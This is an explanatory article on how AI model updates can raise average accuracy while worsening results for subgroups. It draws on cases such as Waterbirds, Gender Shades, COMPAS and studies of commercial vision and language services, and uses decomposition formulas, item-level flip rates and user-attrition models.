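# When AI models improve on average but get worse for some groups of users

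## What does it mean for a model to improve on average and get worse for some?

Between November 2020 and February 2022, Google updated Cloud Vision, a paid service that labels what a photograph contains, and its average accuracy rose slightly. But its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 percentage points over the same period, as Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues found in *Model ChangeLists* (2024).

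Developers often replace their AI models, and they commonly justify the replacement with an aggregate score, which averages a model's results over all test items or all users. A subgroup is a set of users, inputs or situations that share a feature, such as a language, a dialect or a lack of colour in a photograph. Researchers also call a subgroup of test items a slice. The aggregate score can rise while the score on a subgroup falls, and customers seldom hear about the fall. Microsoft, for example, mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements" in the February 2022 release note for its image service. A newspaper that searches its photo archive with such a service, an example Eyuboglu and colleagues use, would want to know if the new model did worse on old black-and-white pictures.

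The same thing happens with language models. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to successive versions of two small open models, asking each question ten times to separate real changes from chance. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points overall, improving in economics, law and psychology but getting worse in physics. Qwen 3 beat Qwen 2.5 by 2.8 points overall but got worse in law. The Qwen result is less certain, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce at least as many questions on which Qwen 3 did worse.

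### Absolute regression, widening gap, constant gap

Suppose nine in ten users belong to a larger group and one in ten to a smaller one. An update raises accuracy for the larger group from 80% to 90%. The smaller group starts at 70%, and the table shows three hypothetical outcomes for it.

| Situation | Larger group | Smaller group | Average over all users | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
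| Absolute regression | 80 → 90 | 70 → 65 | 79 → 87.5 | 10 → 25 |
| Widening gap | 80 → 90 | 70 → 73 | 79 → 88.3 | 10 → 17 |
| Constant gap | 80 → 90 | 70 → 80 | 79 → 89 | 10 → 10 |

Absolute regression is the only case in which the smaller group gets worse answers after the update than before it. If the gap widens, the smaller group still gains, but less than everyone else, and if the gap stays constant, it gains just as much and remains behind. Withdrawing the update would restore the smaller group's results under absolute regression, but would make them worse in the other two cases. The average rises by between 8.5 and 10 points in all three cases, so it is little help in telling them apart.

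Whether a gap counts as constant also depends on how it is measured. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the example of a system that wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The absolute difference is nine percentage points, but the error is ten times as likely for non-binary people. In the table's constant-gap row, the gap stays at ten points, but the ratio of the smaller group's error rate to the larger group's rises from 1.5 to 2. A claim that a gap has stayed constant should therefore include the underlying scores.

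A gap between groups can narrow without the worse-served group gaining anything. Developers can close the gap by making the better-served group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that common methods for enforcing equality between groups will do this in at least some cases, because a strict measure of equality can be met without anyone gaining.

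Published work often doesn't distinguish these situations. The usual term, "performance disparity", means a difference between groups at one moment, and it applies to every row of the table. The word "regression" is also ambiguous, because some researchers count it item by item. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which examines language models that judge whether search results are relevant, defines it as a strict loss of prior capability between versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the reference judgements more often than version 3.1 did, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had judged correctly. A test item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong is called a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) also found flips alongside rising averages, but no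 single signal that predicts which items will flip. Negative flips scattered evenly over a test set need not leave any group worse off, but they add up to an absolute regression when they outnumber the gains within a subgroup.

### Who an average counts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and a system's score is its average mark across them. Each group therefore affects the score in proportion to its share of the items. Barocas and colleagues imagine a test with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong scores 90%. If the test's builders leave out some people's language or photographs, how well the system works for those people doesn't affect the score.

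A user-approval rate is favourable ratings divided by all ratings. It includes only people who respond, and it counts frequent raters many times. According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones, and asking people directly introduces a different bias, because the request prompts some to respond and annoys others. Someone who gave up on a product because it handled their dialect badly leaves no rating.

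Reward scores come from post-training, which teaches a model that has already learned from raw text to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model scores each new answer, and developers average the scores over a collection of prompts. The average depends on both the people whose choices trained the reward model and the people whose prompts are in the collection. If a user's prompts are in the collection but their choices were not used to train the reward model, the score for the answers they receive reflects how much other people would like those answers.

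The obvious remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring and reporting a model's results separately for each subgroup. Barocas and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires drug companies to report clinical trial results this way, by race, gender and age. The lowest accuracy among the subgroups is called worst-group accuracy.

### Waterbirds

The standard demonstration that a model can have high average accuracy but low accuracy on its worst group uses pictures of birds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019), where it appears, studies spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the answer for most training examples but mislead for a minority. In text, for instance, the word "never" often appears when one sentence contradicts another, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever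 the word is present.

For their image test, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or forest. The model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of the landbirds in forest, so guessing from the background was right nearly every time. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird in forest.

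A model trained in the ordinary way, to minimise its average error, classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The model had fitted the rare images it had seen without learning enough about birds to generalise well to others like them.

The average stayed high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set, although they tested on a more balanced set of images. Waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of the training set, so a model could misclassify 40% of them and lower its average by only about half a point. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports a later experiment on the same dataset, in which an ordinary model's accuracy was 98.1% with the training weights, 88.1% with all four groups weighted equally, and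 70.7% on the worst group.

The pattern also appeared in real photographs, not just in the artificial images with pasted birds. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary model to recognise blond hair in a set of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people were men. It scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. When they trained it again with a much stronger penalty on large internal weights, a common way to limit memorisation of the training data, the average rose to 95.8% and the worst-group score fell to 37.8%. A developer who replaced the first model with the second could have reported the higher average as an improvement.

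Researchers still use the Waterbirds dataset, now also in a version with corrected labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group and found that most existing methods then had lower worst-group accuracy. A subgroup's score is also an average, so it can hide worse results for some cases within the subgroup.

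### From single systems to replacements

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known early study, focused on this problem of groups within groups. It tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a face as male or female. The test used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to balance sex and skin type. The products' overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Breaking the results down by sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's product misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

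Earlier face benchmarks had given these errors little weight. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of another. Weighting the error rates for the four groups by each group's share of IJB-A lowers IBM's overall error rate from 12.1% to about 5%, with no change to the product.

*Gender Shades* measured each product once, in the spring of 2017. It found that the products served darker-skinned women worse than others, but could not show whether earlier versions had served them better. Barocas and colleagues record that, according to follow-up work, the three companies then addressed the disparities.

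*Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017), published a year before *Gender Shades*, examined this question for a replacement model. Its main case compared COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, with a simple count of prior offences, which judges could plausibly have relied on before. On 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was right 66% of the time and the simple count 64%. Despite this small difference in accuracy, the two disagreed on 32% of the defendants, so the choice between them mattered.

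To find where the disagreement fell, they looked at false positives, people whom a model marks as high-risk and who do not reoffend. For any set of defendants they computed

Δ = (new model's rate for group B − new model's rate for group A) − (old model's rate for group B − old model's rate for group A).

A Δ of zero means the gap between the groups is the same under both models. The algorithm splits the defendants by sex, age, seriousness of the charge or juvenile record, choosing at each step the feature across which Δ varies most significantly. It stops when no significant split remains, and here it produced seven subgroups. Among young men, the racial gap in false positives was large under COMPAS and almost zero under the simple count.

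This was the right comparison for a replacement, but Δ measures a change in the gap between two groups. It grows equally whether group B's rate rises or group A's rate falls, so it cannot by itself show that a group got worse in absolute terms. In a second example from the paper, a hypothetical lending model, Chouldechova and G'Sell added race and marital status to the model's inputs. Among unmarried people with at least a college education, the gap in approvals between men and women shrank considerably, mostly because approvals for the men fell steeply.

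### A lower score and a harmed person

A fall in a test score is evidence about a model's output on certain inputs. Whether it harms anyone depends on who encounters those inputs, what they use the output for, and whether somebody catches the mistake. A false positive from COMPAS may contribute to a judge's decision to keep someone in jail. A missing tag on an old photograph may waste a picture editor's afternoon, but it doesn't affect a customer who uploads only colour pictures.

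Whether an update makes a model worse for someone also depends on the kind of mistake it makes, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Barocas and colleagues describe a face-recognition system on an office door. An employee it fails to recognise is stuck outside and may feel singled out, while the employer bears the loss if it admits a stranger. An update could replace some errors of one kind with errors of the other, shifting harm between employees and the employer without changing accuracy.

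A better score for a group does not always mean a better outcome for it. Some people see face recognition as a threat however well it works on them, and greater accuracy may only make them easier to track. Accuracy also does not measure whether output stereotypes or demeans people, so an update can harm a group without changing the group's test scores.

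## How can an average rise while a group's results fall?

A model's average accuracy across users is the sum of w × a over all groups, where w is a group's share of users and a is the model's accuracy on that group. The average can rise because the accuracies change, because the shares change, or both.

### Accuracies and shares

Demographers met the same problem with death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if its death rate is lower at every age. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that splits the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their age mix and a part due to their death rates at each age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) restates the formula and compares it with a later method from economics.

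The formula works equally well for a model update. If w and a are a group's share and accuracy before the update, and w′ and a′ are the same figures afterwards, the group contributes w′a′ − wa to the change in the average. That difference is equal to

½(w + w′)(a′ − a) + ½(a + a′)(w′ − w).

To check this, multiply out the brackets: the mixed terms wa′ and w′a each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Adding up over the groups gives

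change in the average = sum of (mean share × change in accuracy) + sum of (mean accuracy × change in share).

Vaupel and Canudas-Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* calls the two parts of a change in an average direct and compositional. Calculating them requires only each group's share and score, so a developer could publish those figures without revealing anything about individual users.

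When a developer runs both models on the same test set, each group's share of the data stays fixed, so any change in the average comes from changes in the groups' results. In live use, the mix of users can also change, so a change in a figure such as the approval rate can come from both.

### A large loss in a small group

An average can rise while a small group's results fall because each group affects the average in proportion to its size. For example, if an update raises accuracy from 80% to 83% for 98% of users and cuts it from 70% to 40% for the other 2%, the larger group's gain adds 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 points to the average and the smaller group's loss subtracts 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. Average accuracy rises by 2.34 points, from 79.8% to 82.14%.

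The same arithmetic shows how large a loss an average can hide. Let p be the smaller group's share, m the larger group's gain, L the smaller group's loss and d the change in the average. Then d = (1 − p)m − pL, and so

L = ((1 − p)m − d) / p.

With the numbers above, the formula gives the correct loss, (2.94 − 2.34) / 0.02 = 30 points. Someone who knows only that the average did not fall has to set d to zero, and the formula then gives 147 points, more than twice the 70 points the group started with. Even if the model had stopped working altogether for these users, the average would still have risen by 1.54 points.

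The next table keeps the larger group's gain at 3 points and the smaller group's starting accuracy at 70%.

| Smaller group's share | Largest loss if the average does not fall | Largest loss if the average rises by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 30% | 7 points | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 27 points | 17 points |
| 2% | all 70 points | all 70 points |

In the middle column, the loss reaches the full 70 points when the group's share falls to about 4%. For smaller groups, the average can hold steady whatever the group's result.

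These limits assume that the reader knows m. If a release note gives only the average, the reader can only say that a group that started at 80% cannot have gained more than 20 points. If 70% of users gained that much, the average could rise by 2.34 points while results for the other 30% fell by almost 39 points.

### When every group gets worse

The compositional part can raise the average even when results fall for every group. Suppose an update lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 89% for one group and from 60% to 59% for the other, while the first group grows from half of the users to 70%. The average rises from 75% to 0.7 × 89% + 0.3 × 59% = 80%. The direct part of this five-point rise is −1 and the compositional part is +6.

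This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes milder related paradoxes that are just as easy to encounter. In Yule's association paradox, a relationship appears in the total even though none exists within the groups. If the two groups had stayed at 90% and 60%, the same shift in shares would have raised the average by six points. In the amalgamation paradox, the effect in the total is larger or smaller than in any group. If both groups had gained one point, the average would have risen by seven, and a developer who credited the whole gain to the new model would have overstated the improvement sevenfold.

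Kitagawa's formula weights each group by the mean of its old and new shares, but other weights can lead to a different conclusion. For example, suppose two groups of equal size both start at 80%. One rises to 90%, the other falls to 60%, and the first group grows to 90% of users. The average rises by seven points, and the way this rise is divided up depends on the choice of shares, as follows.

| Shares used to weight the changes in accuracy | Direct part | Compositional part |
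|---|---|---|
| Old (50/50) | −5 | +12 |
| Mean of old and new (70/30) | +1 | +6 |
| New (90/10) | +7 | 0 |

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, studied such reversals in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method from economics that includes Kitagawa's as a special case. They found that small samples and contrived numbers do not fully explain the reversals. For a model update, the old shares better reflect what happened to the people who were using the model when it changed. The new shares give little weight to a group whose members have left, even if they left because of the update.

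### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled how bad service can change the shares. Their model runs in rounds, and in each round

a group's users next round = its users now × the fraction who stay + its new users.

The fraction of a group's users who stay falls as the model's error on that group rises. In the simplest version, the fraction who leave equals the error rate.

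For example, a model might serve two groups with 90% and 60% accuracy. Each group starts with 1,000 users, gains 1,000 per round, and loses a share equal to the model's error rate for that group. A group stops growing when departures match arrivals, which happens at 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 users for the better-served group and 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500 for the other. The split reaches about 70 to 30 after seven rounds and settles at 80 to 20. Average accuracy for current users rises from 75% to 84% without any change to the model.

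Retraining then makes results worse for the group whose share has shrunk. If a developer retrains on data from current users and minimises the average error, that group counts for less each time. Hashimoto and colleagues show this with a model that must choose one number for two groups, one wanting −1 and the other 1. The error is the distance from the number a user wanted. At 0, everyone has an error of 1. But if the first group makes up 51% of users, choosing −1 gives the lowest average error. The average error drops from 1 to 0.98, but the smaller group's error doubles to 2 while the larger group's falls to zero.

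This can happen even to a group that starts out as large and well served as the others. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues started two groups with the same number of users and similar, high accuracy, and retrained a simple classifier every round. Chance differences in accuracy left one group with slightly fewer users, so the next classifier fitted the other group slightly better. In most runs, the group that had fallen behind lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 it supplied almost no data.

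The evidence that people stop using a system that serves them poorly is weaker. Hashimoto and colleagues asked crowd workers to copy out tweets using an autocomplete system and then say whether they would keep using it. Some copied tweets in African-American English and others in Standard American English, and the study collected 1,000 responses across ten systems. In a simulation built on these responses, about 70% of the African-American English group stayed when the system was trained in the ordinary way, compared with 85% when training gave more weight to the examples with the largest errors. This supports a link between better service and staying, but the workers only reported what they would do, and the tweets they copied were not their own.

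A newer paper on recommendation systems, *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), models a service with a majority and a niche group of users. Both groups visit more often when the service matches their taste and less often when it doesn't. Under some conditions, if the majority's share is above a threshold, the niche users eventually all leave while the majority stays. Under other conditions, both groups stay. In logs of about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service, listeners with niche tastes left at disproportionate rates, as the model would predict.

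New arrivals can add to the effect. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 1,000 users in two almost equal groups. Users in one group have a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation, and users in the other have a 40% chance. Those who receive none may leave, and each replacement is more likely to come from whichever group is already larger. In the simulation, the better-served group gradually comes to dominate the user base.

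### Per item, per group or per speaker

Even if nobody leaves, the average depends on how much weight each group gets. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) sets these weights with a single number, τ. Each language's weight is proportional to n^τ, where n is its number of speakers. Setting τ to 1 counts every speaker equally, while setting it to 0 counts every language equally.

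Suppose the two groups from the first example speak different languages, one with 98 million speakers and the other with 2 million. The update raised results for the larger language from 80% to 83% and lowered them for the smaller one from 70% to 40%.

| Weighting | Smaller language's weight | Average before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per speaker (τ = 1) | 2% | 79.8 → 82.14 | +2.34 |
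| In between (τ = 0.5) | 12.5% | 78.75 → 77.625 | −1.125 |
| Per language (τ = 0) | 50% | 75 → 61.5 | −13.5 |

The smaller language lost ten times as many points as the larger one gained, so the update raises the average only if the smaller language's weight is below one eleventh. The right weight depends on whose losses ought to count and how much, which arithmetic cannot determine.

Blasi and colleagues applied their measure to published results, on a scale where 1 would mean the best possible technology for everyone. In 2021, translation from English scored 0.25 when every speaker counted equally but only about 0.005 when every language did, because the results covered 101 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages. The choice of τ also changes which languages a developer should improve first. Mandarin and Hindi come first when speakers count equally, small languages such as North Sami and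 Warlpiri when languages count equally, and languages such as Amharic and Yoruba when τ is set between the two.

Most benchmarks give every question equal weight, so the kinds of question that appear most often have the most influence on the average. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined this effect in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models. They grouped questions that a model treats alike, then removed some from the overrepresented groups. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Part of the original PubMedQA score therefore reflected the mix of questions.

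Sometimes the weighting makes little difference. *PRiSM* (2026), a benchmark for speech models, weights its tasks by the logarithm of their size, a compromise between weighting every item equally and weighting every task equally. In one of its settings, the ranking of models stayed fairly stable under every weighting tested, and Whisper always came first.

Weighting groups equally does not remove the problem either, because the result is still an average. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) ranks models by their mean accuracy over 91 languages, each counted once. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first, but another model was better in 36 of the languages. The rankings for individual languages correlated strongly with the overall ranking, so the average was a good guide to the general order of the models, but it did not reliably show which model was best for a particular language.

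### Gains and losses item by item

An evaluator who doesn't know which groups to look for can still compare the two models one item at a time. A net gain of two points could mean that the new model gets an extra 2% of items right and loses none, or that it gains 10% and loses 8%. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all items that flip from right to wrong. Positive flips are the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative one. Flips occur even when a model does not improve. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. Language models behave similarly. After the small training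 run in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), accuracy on other tasks changed by only 0.05 points, although 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong.

Published regression rates are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, but 8% of all items go from right to wrong. Yan and colleagues divide by all items, which gives a rate of 8%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* divides by the items that the old model got right, which gives 10%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make, which here is 8 / 18, or 44%.

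Some flips between right and wrong answers happen by chance. On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess correctly before an update and wrongly after it without losing any knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for this by estimating how many flips guessing alone would produce. In its example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and the correction reduces the apparent loss from 10% of questions to about 6%.

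Eyuboglu and colleagues summarise an update with two numbers, the mean and the spread of the change per item. Score each item +1 if the new model corrects it, −1 if the new model breaks it and 0 otherwise. The mean μ is the change in accuracy, and the spread σ is the standard deviation:

μ = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

σ² = positive flip rate + negative flip rate − μ².

If an update corrects 2% of a model's answers and makes none wrong, the mean change in score (μ) is 0.02 and the standard deviation (σ) is 0.14. If it corrects 10% and makes 8% wrong, μ is the same but σ is 0.42. A customer who sees a small μ and a high σ can tell that the update made many answers better and many worse. For example, when OpenAI updated GPT-3 in 2022, its mean score on a set of questions rose by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its answers got better on 21.2% of the questions and worse on 14%.

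An average can rise while a group's results fall if the losses are concentrated in that group. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 100 of which belong to one group, and an update makes the model get 100 items right that it previously got wrong and 80 wrong that it previously got right. If these changes are spread evenly, the group gains ten items and loses eight, so its accuracy rises by two percentage points, the same as overall accuracy. If all 80 losses and none of the gains fall in the group, its accuracy drops by 80 points. Both μ and σ are the same in the two cases, so neither can be used to tell where the losses fell.

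The negative flip rate does, however, limit how far a group's accuracy can fall. The items in a group that flip from right to wrong cannot outnumber those in the whole test set, so the group's accuracy can fall by at most the negative flip rate divided by the group's share of the items. For the group of 100, that limit is 8% / 10%, or 80 points, which rules out very little. But if a developer could show a negative flip rate of 0.1%, no group that made up at least 2% of the test could have lost more than five points, even if no one had measured it separately.

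## How often have real model updates helped on average and hurt a group?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens. Providers publish little about what an update changed, and outsiders can compare two versions only if someone saved the old one's answers before the provider replaced it. The most extensive comparison by subgroup, Eyuboglu and colleagues' study of six commercial updates, found dozens of drops in performance on particular kinds of photograph but no statistically significant drops on particular kinds of question. Most other studies either report gaps between groups or count individual items that change from right to wrong.

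### Six commercial updates

Three of the six updates were to photo-tagging services from Google, Microsoft and the smaller company EveryPixel. The other three were to language models from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. For the tagging services, Eyuboglu and colleagues compared answers saved in November 2020 and February 2022. Each test item paired a photograph with a category such as "horse". A service was right if it gave the tag when the object was in the picture, or omitted it when the object was absent. Over about 1.6 million pairs, Microsoft's accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points and Google's by 0.7 points, while EveryPixel's fell by 0.5 points.

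Many more answers changed than these averages suggest. Google's update had a mean change (μ) of 0.007 and a spread (σ) of 0.172, which imply that it corrected about 1.8% of the answers and made about 1.1% wrong that had been right. Among pairs where the object was present, more than 10% of Google's answers changed.

The dataset had no labels for features such as lighting or setting, so the researchers had to find most of the slices automatically. They used CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers that are close together when the content is similar. A clustering algorithm then grouped photographs that resembled one another and on which the two versions had similar patterns of right and wrong answers. When the researchers gave those patterns more weight, the slices explained more of the change between versions, but the photographs in each slice had less in common.

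A program then described each slice by choosing from phrases that a language model had written, and the researchers looked through the photographs and corrected the description. For some slices, they also labelled a sample of photographs to estimate precision, the share of photographs in the slice that fit the description, and recall, the share of all fitting photographs in the dataset that the slice contains.

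Finally, they tested whether each service's accuracy had changed on each slice, using a stricter significance threshold because they ran many tests. On 103 image slices, the accuracy of at least one service changed significantly. Accuracy fell significantly in 63 cases, and in 52 of those it fell by more than five points.

Google's accuracy fell by more than 60 points on stop signs, 40.9 points on people playing baseball, 20.8 points on people skiing or snowboarding, and 17.7 points on people in black-and-white photographs. Microsoft's new version was better overall but significantly worse at tagging cats, and more than ten points worse at tagging horses in old black-and-white photographs. EveryPixel got worse overall but better at tagging cats near windows, in bathrooms and on keyboards.

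### Checking the count

Eyuboglu and colleagues describe the 63 falls as cases where an update improved performance overall but hurt it on a slice. That description doesn't fit EveryPixel, whose average fell. Microsoft accounts for 14 of the 63 falls, and Google and EveryPixel account for the other 49. Of those 49, only Google's fit the description.

The method may also exaggerate the falls. The clustering algorithm used both versions' mistakes to form the slices, and the paper describes no separate set of photographs for testing them. Even if an update changed answers at random, grouping photographs partly by the models' mistakes could produce some slices with a large fall. The stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects for the number of slices tested but not for how the algorithm chose them. Testing the same slices on new photographs would show how much of each fall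 was real.

The stop-sign slice contains 103 photographs and has an estimated recall of 63%, so the dataset probably has about 155 photographs of stop signs, with more than 50 of them outside the slice. If Google's accuracy on those did not change, its accuracy over all stop signs fell by about 38 points instead of 60. That is still a large fall, but Eyuboglu and colleagues note that a slice with such low recall might not belong in a final report.

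The evidence that performance fell on photographs of people skiing is stronger. About 98% of the slice's 135 photographs show people skiing, and the slice contains about 96% of all such photographs in the dataset. The algorithm therefore cannot have picked out only the skiers that Google's new version missed.

Some of the largest changes in accuracy may come from how the services word their tags. Each service has its own tags, so the researchers matched them to the dataset's categories using WordNet, a database that lists narrower terms under broader ones. A tag narrower than the category counted as correct, such as "toboggan" for "sled", but a broader one did not. If a new version tagged stop signs as "sign", its measured accuracy on them would fall sharply even though it still detected them. A customer who searched for "stop sign" would miss those photographs whether the service had changed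 the tag or failed to detect the sign.

The study probably missed other falls, because the slices explain only 12.4% of the item-to-item variation in how Google's results changed and 5.3% in how Microsoft's did. The 63 falls also can't be used to estimate how likely an update is to harm a typical group, because the algorithm searched for places where the two versions differed.

### Three language models

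Eyuboglu and colleagues compared saved answers to 4,470 questions from older and newer versions of language models. The older versions were dated between March and June 2022, and the newer ones were dated November 2022. Answers earned partial credit for words they shared with a reference answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.038 for OpenAI's GPT-3, 0.023 for Cohere's model and 0.059 for AI21's.

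Scores fell on 11 of 31 slices. Only three of the falls were larger than 0.03, and none was statistically significant. GPT-3's score rose by 0.15 on geography but fell by 0.05 on basketball and 0.01 on biology. Cohere's model dropped 0.04 on questions beginning with "where", and AI21's dropped 0.02 on medicine.

The grouping method may partly explain why these drops were smaller than those for photographs. The clustering algorithm only suggested topics, and a separate language model then sorted the questions by topic without using the tested models' mistakes. This gave the researchers less opportunity to select questions that the models had happened to get wrong.

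But the slices were too small to rule out moderate falls. The basketball slice had 57 questions, and each model's score changes had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 across all questions. If basketball questions varied as much, the margin of error on their average change would be about ±0.08, so a fall of 0.05 could easily be chance. Detecting a fall of that size would take about 140 questions, and more after allowing for the tests on other slices. So although GPT-3's answers got worse on 14% of all questions, the study could not show whether those losses clustered in any topic.

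### Accents and gender

The saved image tags came from HAPI, a database that also allows some comparisons between groups of people. To build it, Chen, Jin and colleagues (*HAPI*, 2022) collected about 1.76 million answers from commercial speech, image and text services between 2020 and 2022. They found that performance had shifted in more than 60% of 63 pairings of a service with a test set. *How Did the Model Change?* (2022) had earlier found shifts in 12 of 36 pairings between 2020 and 2021, some up and some down.

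Whether a service gets better or worse can depend on the test. Google's image service got 1% worse on one set of photographs and 3.7% better on another over the same period. According to *Machine Learning API Shift Assessments*, some services became notably worse on one class of input and better on another.

How much the average changes also depends on how researchers calculate it. On largely the same photographs, EveryPixel's accuracy fell by more than 20% in HAPI but by 0.5 points in the study by Eyuboglu and colleagues. HAPI compares the full list of tags for each photograph with the correct list. Eyuboglu and colleagues scored every pairing of a photograph with a category, including those where the object was absent and the service only had to leave out the tag. They also used a different set of labels.

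One of HAPI's test sets contains 2,000 recordings of people with American, French or German accents saying a digit in English. The accuracy of Google's speech service on these recordings rose from 30.1% in 2020 to 52.8% in 2022, but the gap between the accents it recognized best and worst widened. Microsoft's accuracy on the same recordings fell from 82.7% to 78.3%. In image tagging, Microsoft's accuracy rose by 10%, but the gap between its accuracy on photographs of men and on photographs of women widened.

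The cases in which accuracy rose are evidence that gaps between groups widened, but not that any group's accuracy fell. Google's average rose by more than 20 points, so accuracy may well have improved for speakers with all three accents. Chen and colleagues found that disparities between groups were consistent over time across the services they examined.

### Mistakes that every service makes

A service can also improve while continuing to fail the same people. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used HAPI to study which mistakes get corrected. They argue that a person who gets a wrong result from one service can often try another, so the most important question is whether every service fails them.

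One study examined each case in which one of three competing services improved by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, both rivals had also failed on 27% of the items that the improving service initially got wrong, but these shared failures made up only 10% of its corrections. This suggests that a service was roughly a third as likely to correct a mistake that both rivals shared as one that at least one rival avoided.

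This result is about people the service failed before the update and still fails afterwards, so the update did not leave them worse off.

One of the updates, however, created new failures shared by all three services. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service reduced its error rate by 2.5 percentage points on a set of Chinese-language reviews that the services had to classify as positive or negative. It began to correctly classify 78 reviews that both rivals got wrong, but it also began to misclassify 78 others that it alone had classified correctly. The number of reviews that all three services got wrong therefore did not change.

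Some items may be hard for any model. In one set of photographs of facial expressions, ten people labelled each picture. The services were more likely to fail together on pictures that people disagreed about. But they also failed together on some pictures that all or most people labelled the same way, so difficulty explains only part of these shared failures.

Toups and colleagues also found that shared failures can be concentrated in a group of people. They used 656 photographs to examine two models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. Compared with what would be expected if their mistakes were independent, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The models were compared at a single point in time, so the result can't show whether an update had widened the difference.

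### Answers that flip between versions

Researchers have also measured negative flip rates for language models. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) did this for several small open models. For each task, they trained the old and new models in the same way on the same examples, then compared their answers. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* includes a similar test of systems that turn a request to a virtual assistant into a structured command. The last row of the table comes from that test, and the other rows are from *MUSCLE*.

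| Update | Task | Accuracy | Items that went from right to wrong | Share of the old model's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | Choosing how a passage continues | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1 → Phi 1.5 | Choosing how a passage continues | 32.4% → 69.8% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Vicuna 1.3 → Vicuna 1.5 | Everyday physical reasoning | 74.7% → 75.5% | 9.9% | 13% |
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | School mathematics | 24.5% → 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
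| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 | School mathematics | 30.0% → 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Smaller → larger language model | Requests to a virtual assistant | 85.7% → 87.0% | 3.3% | 4% |

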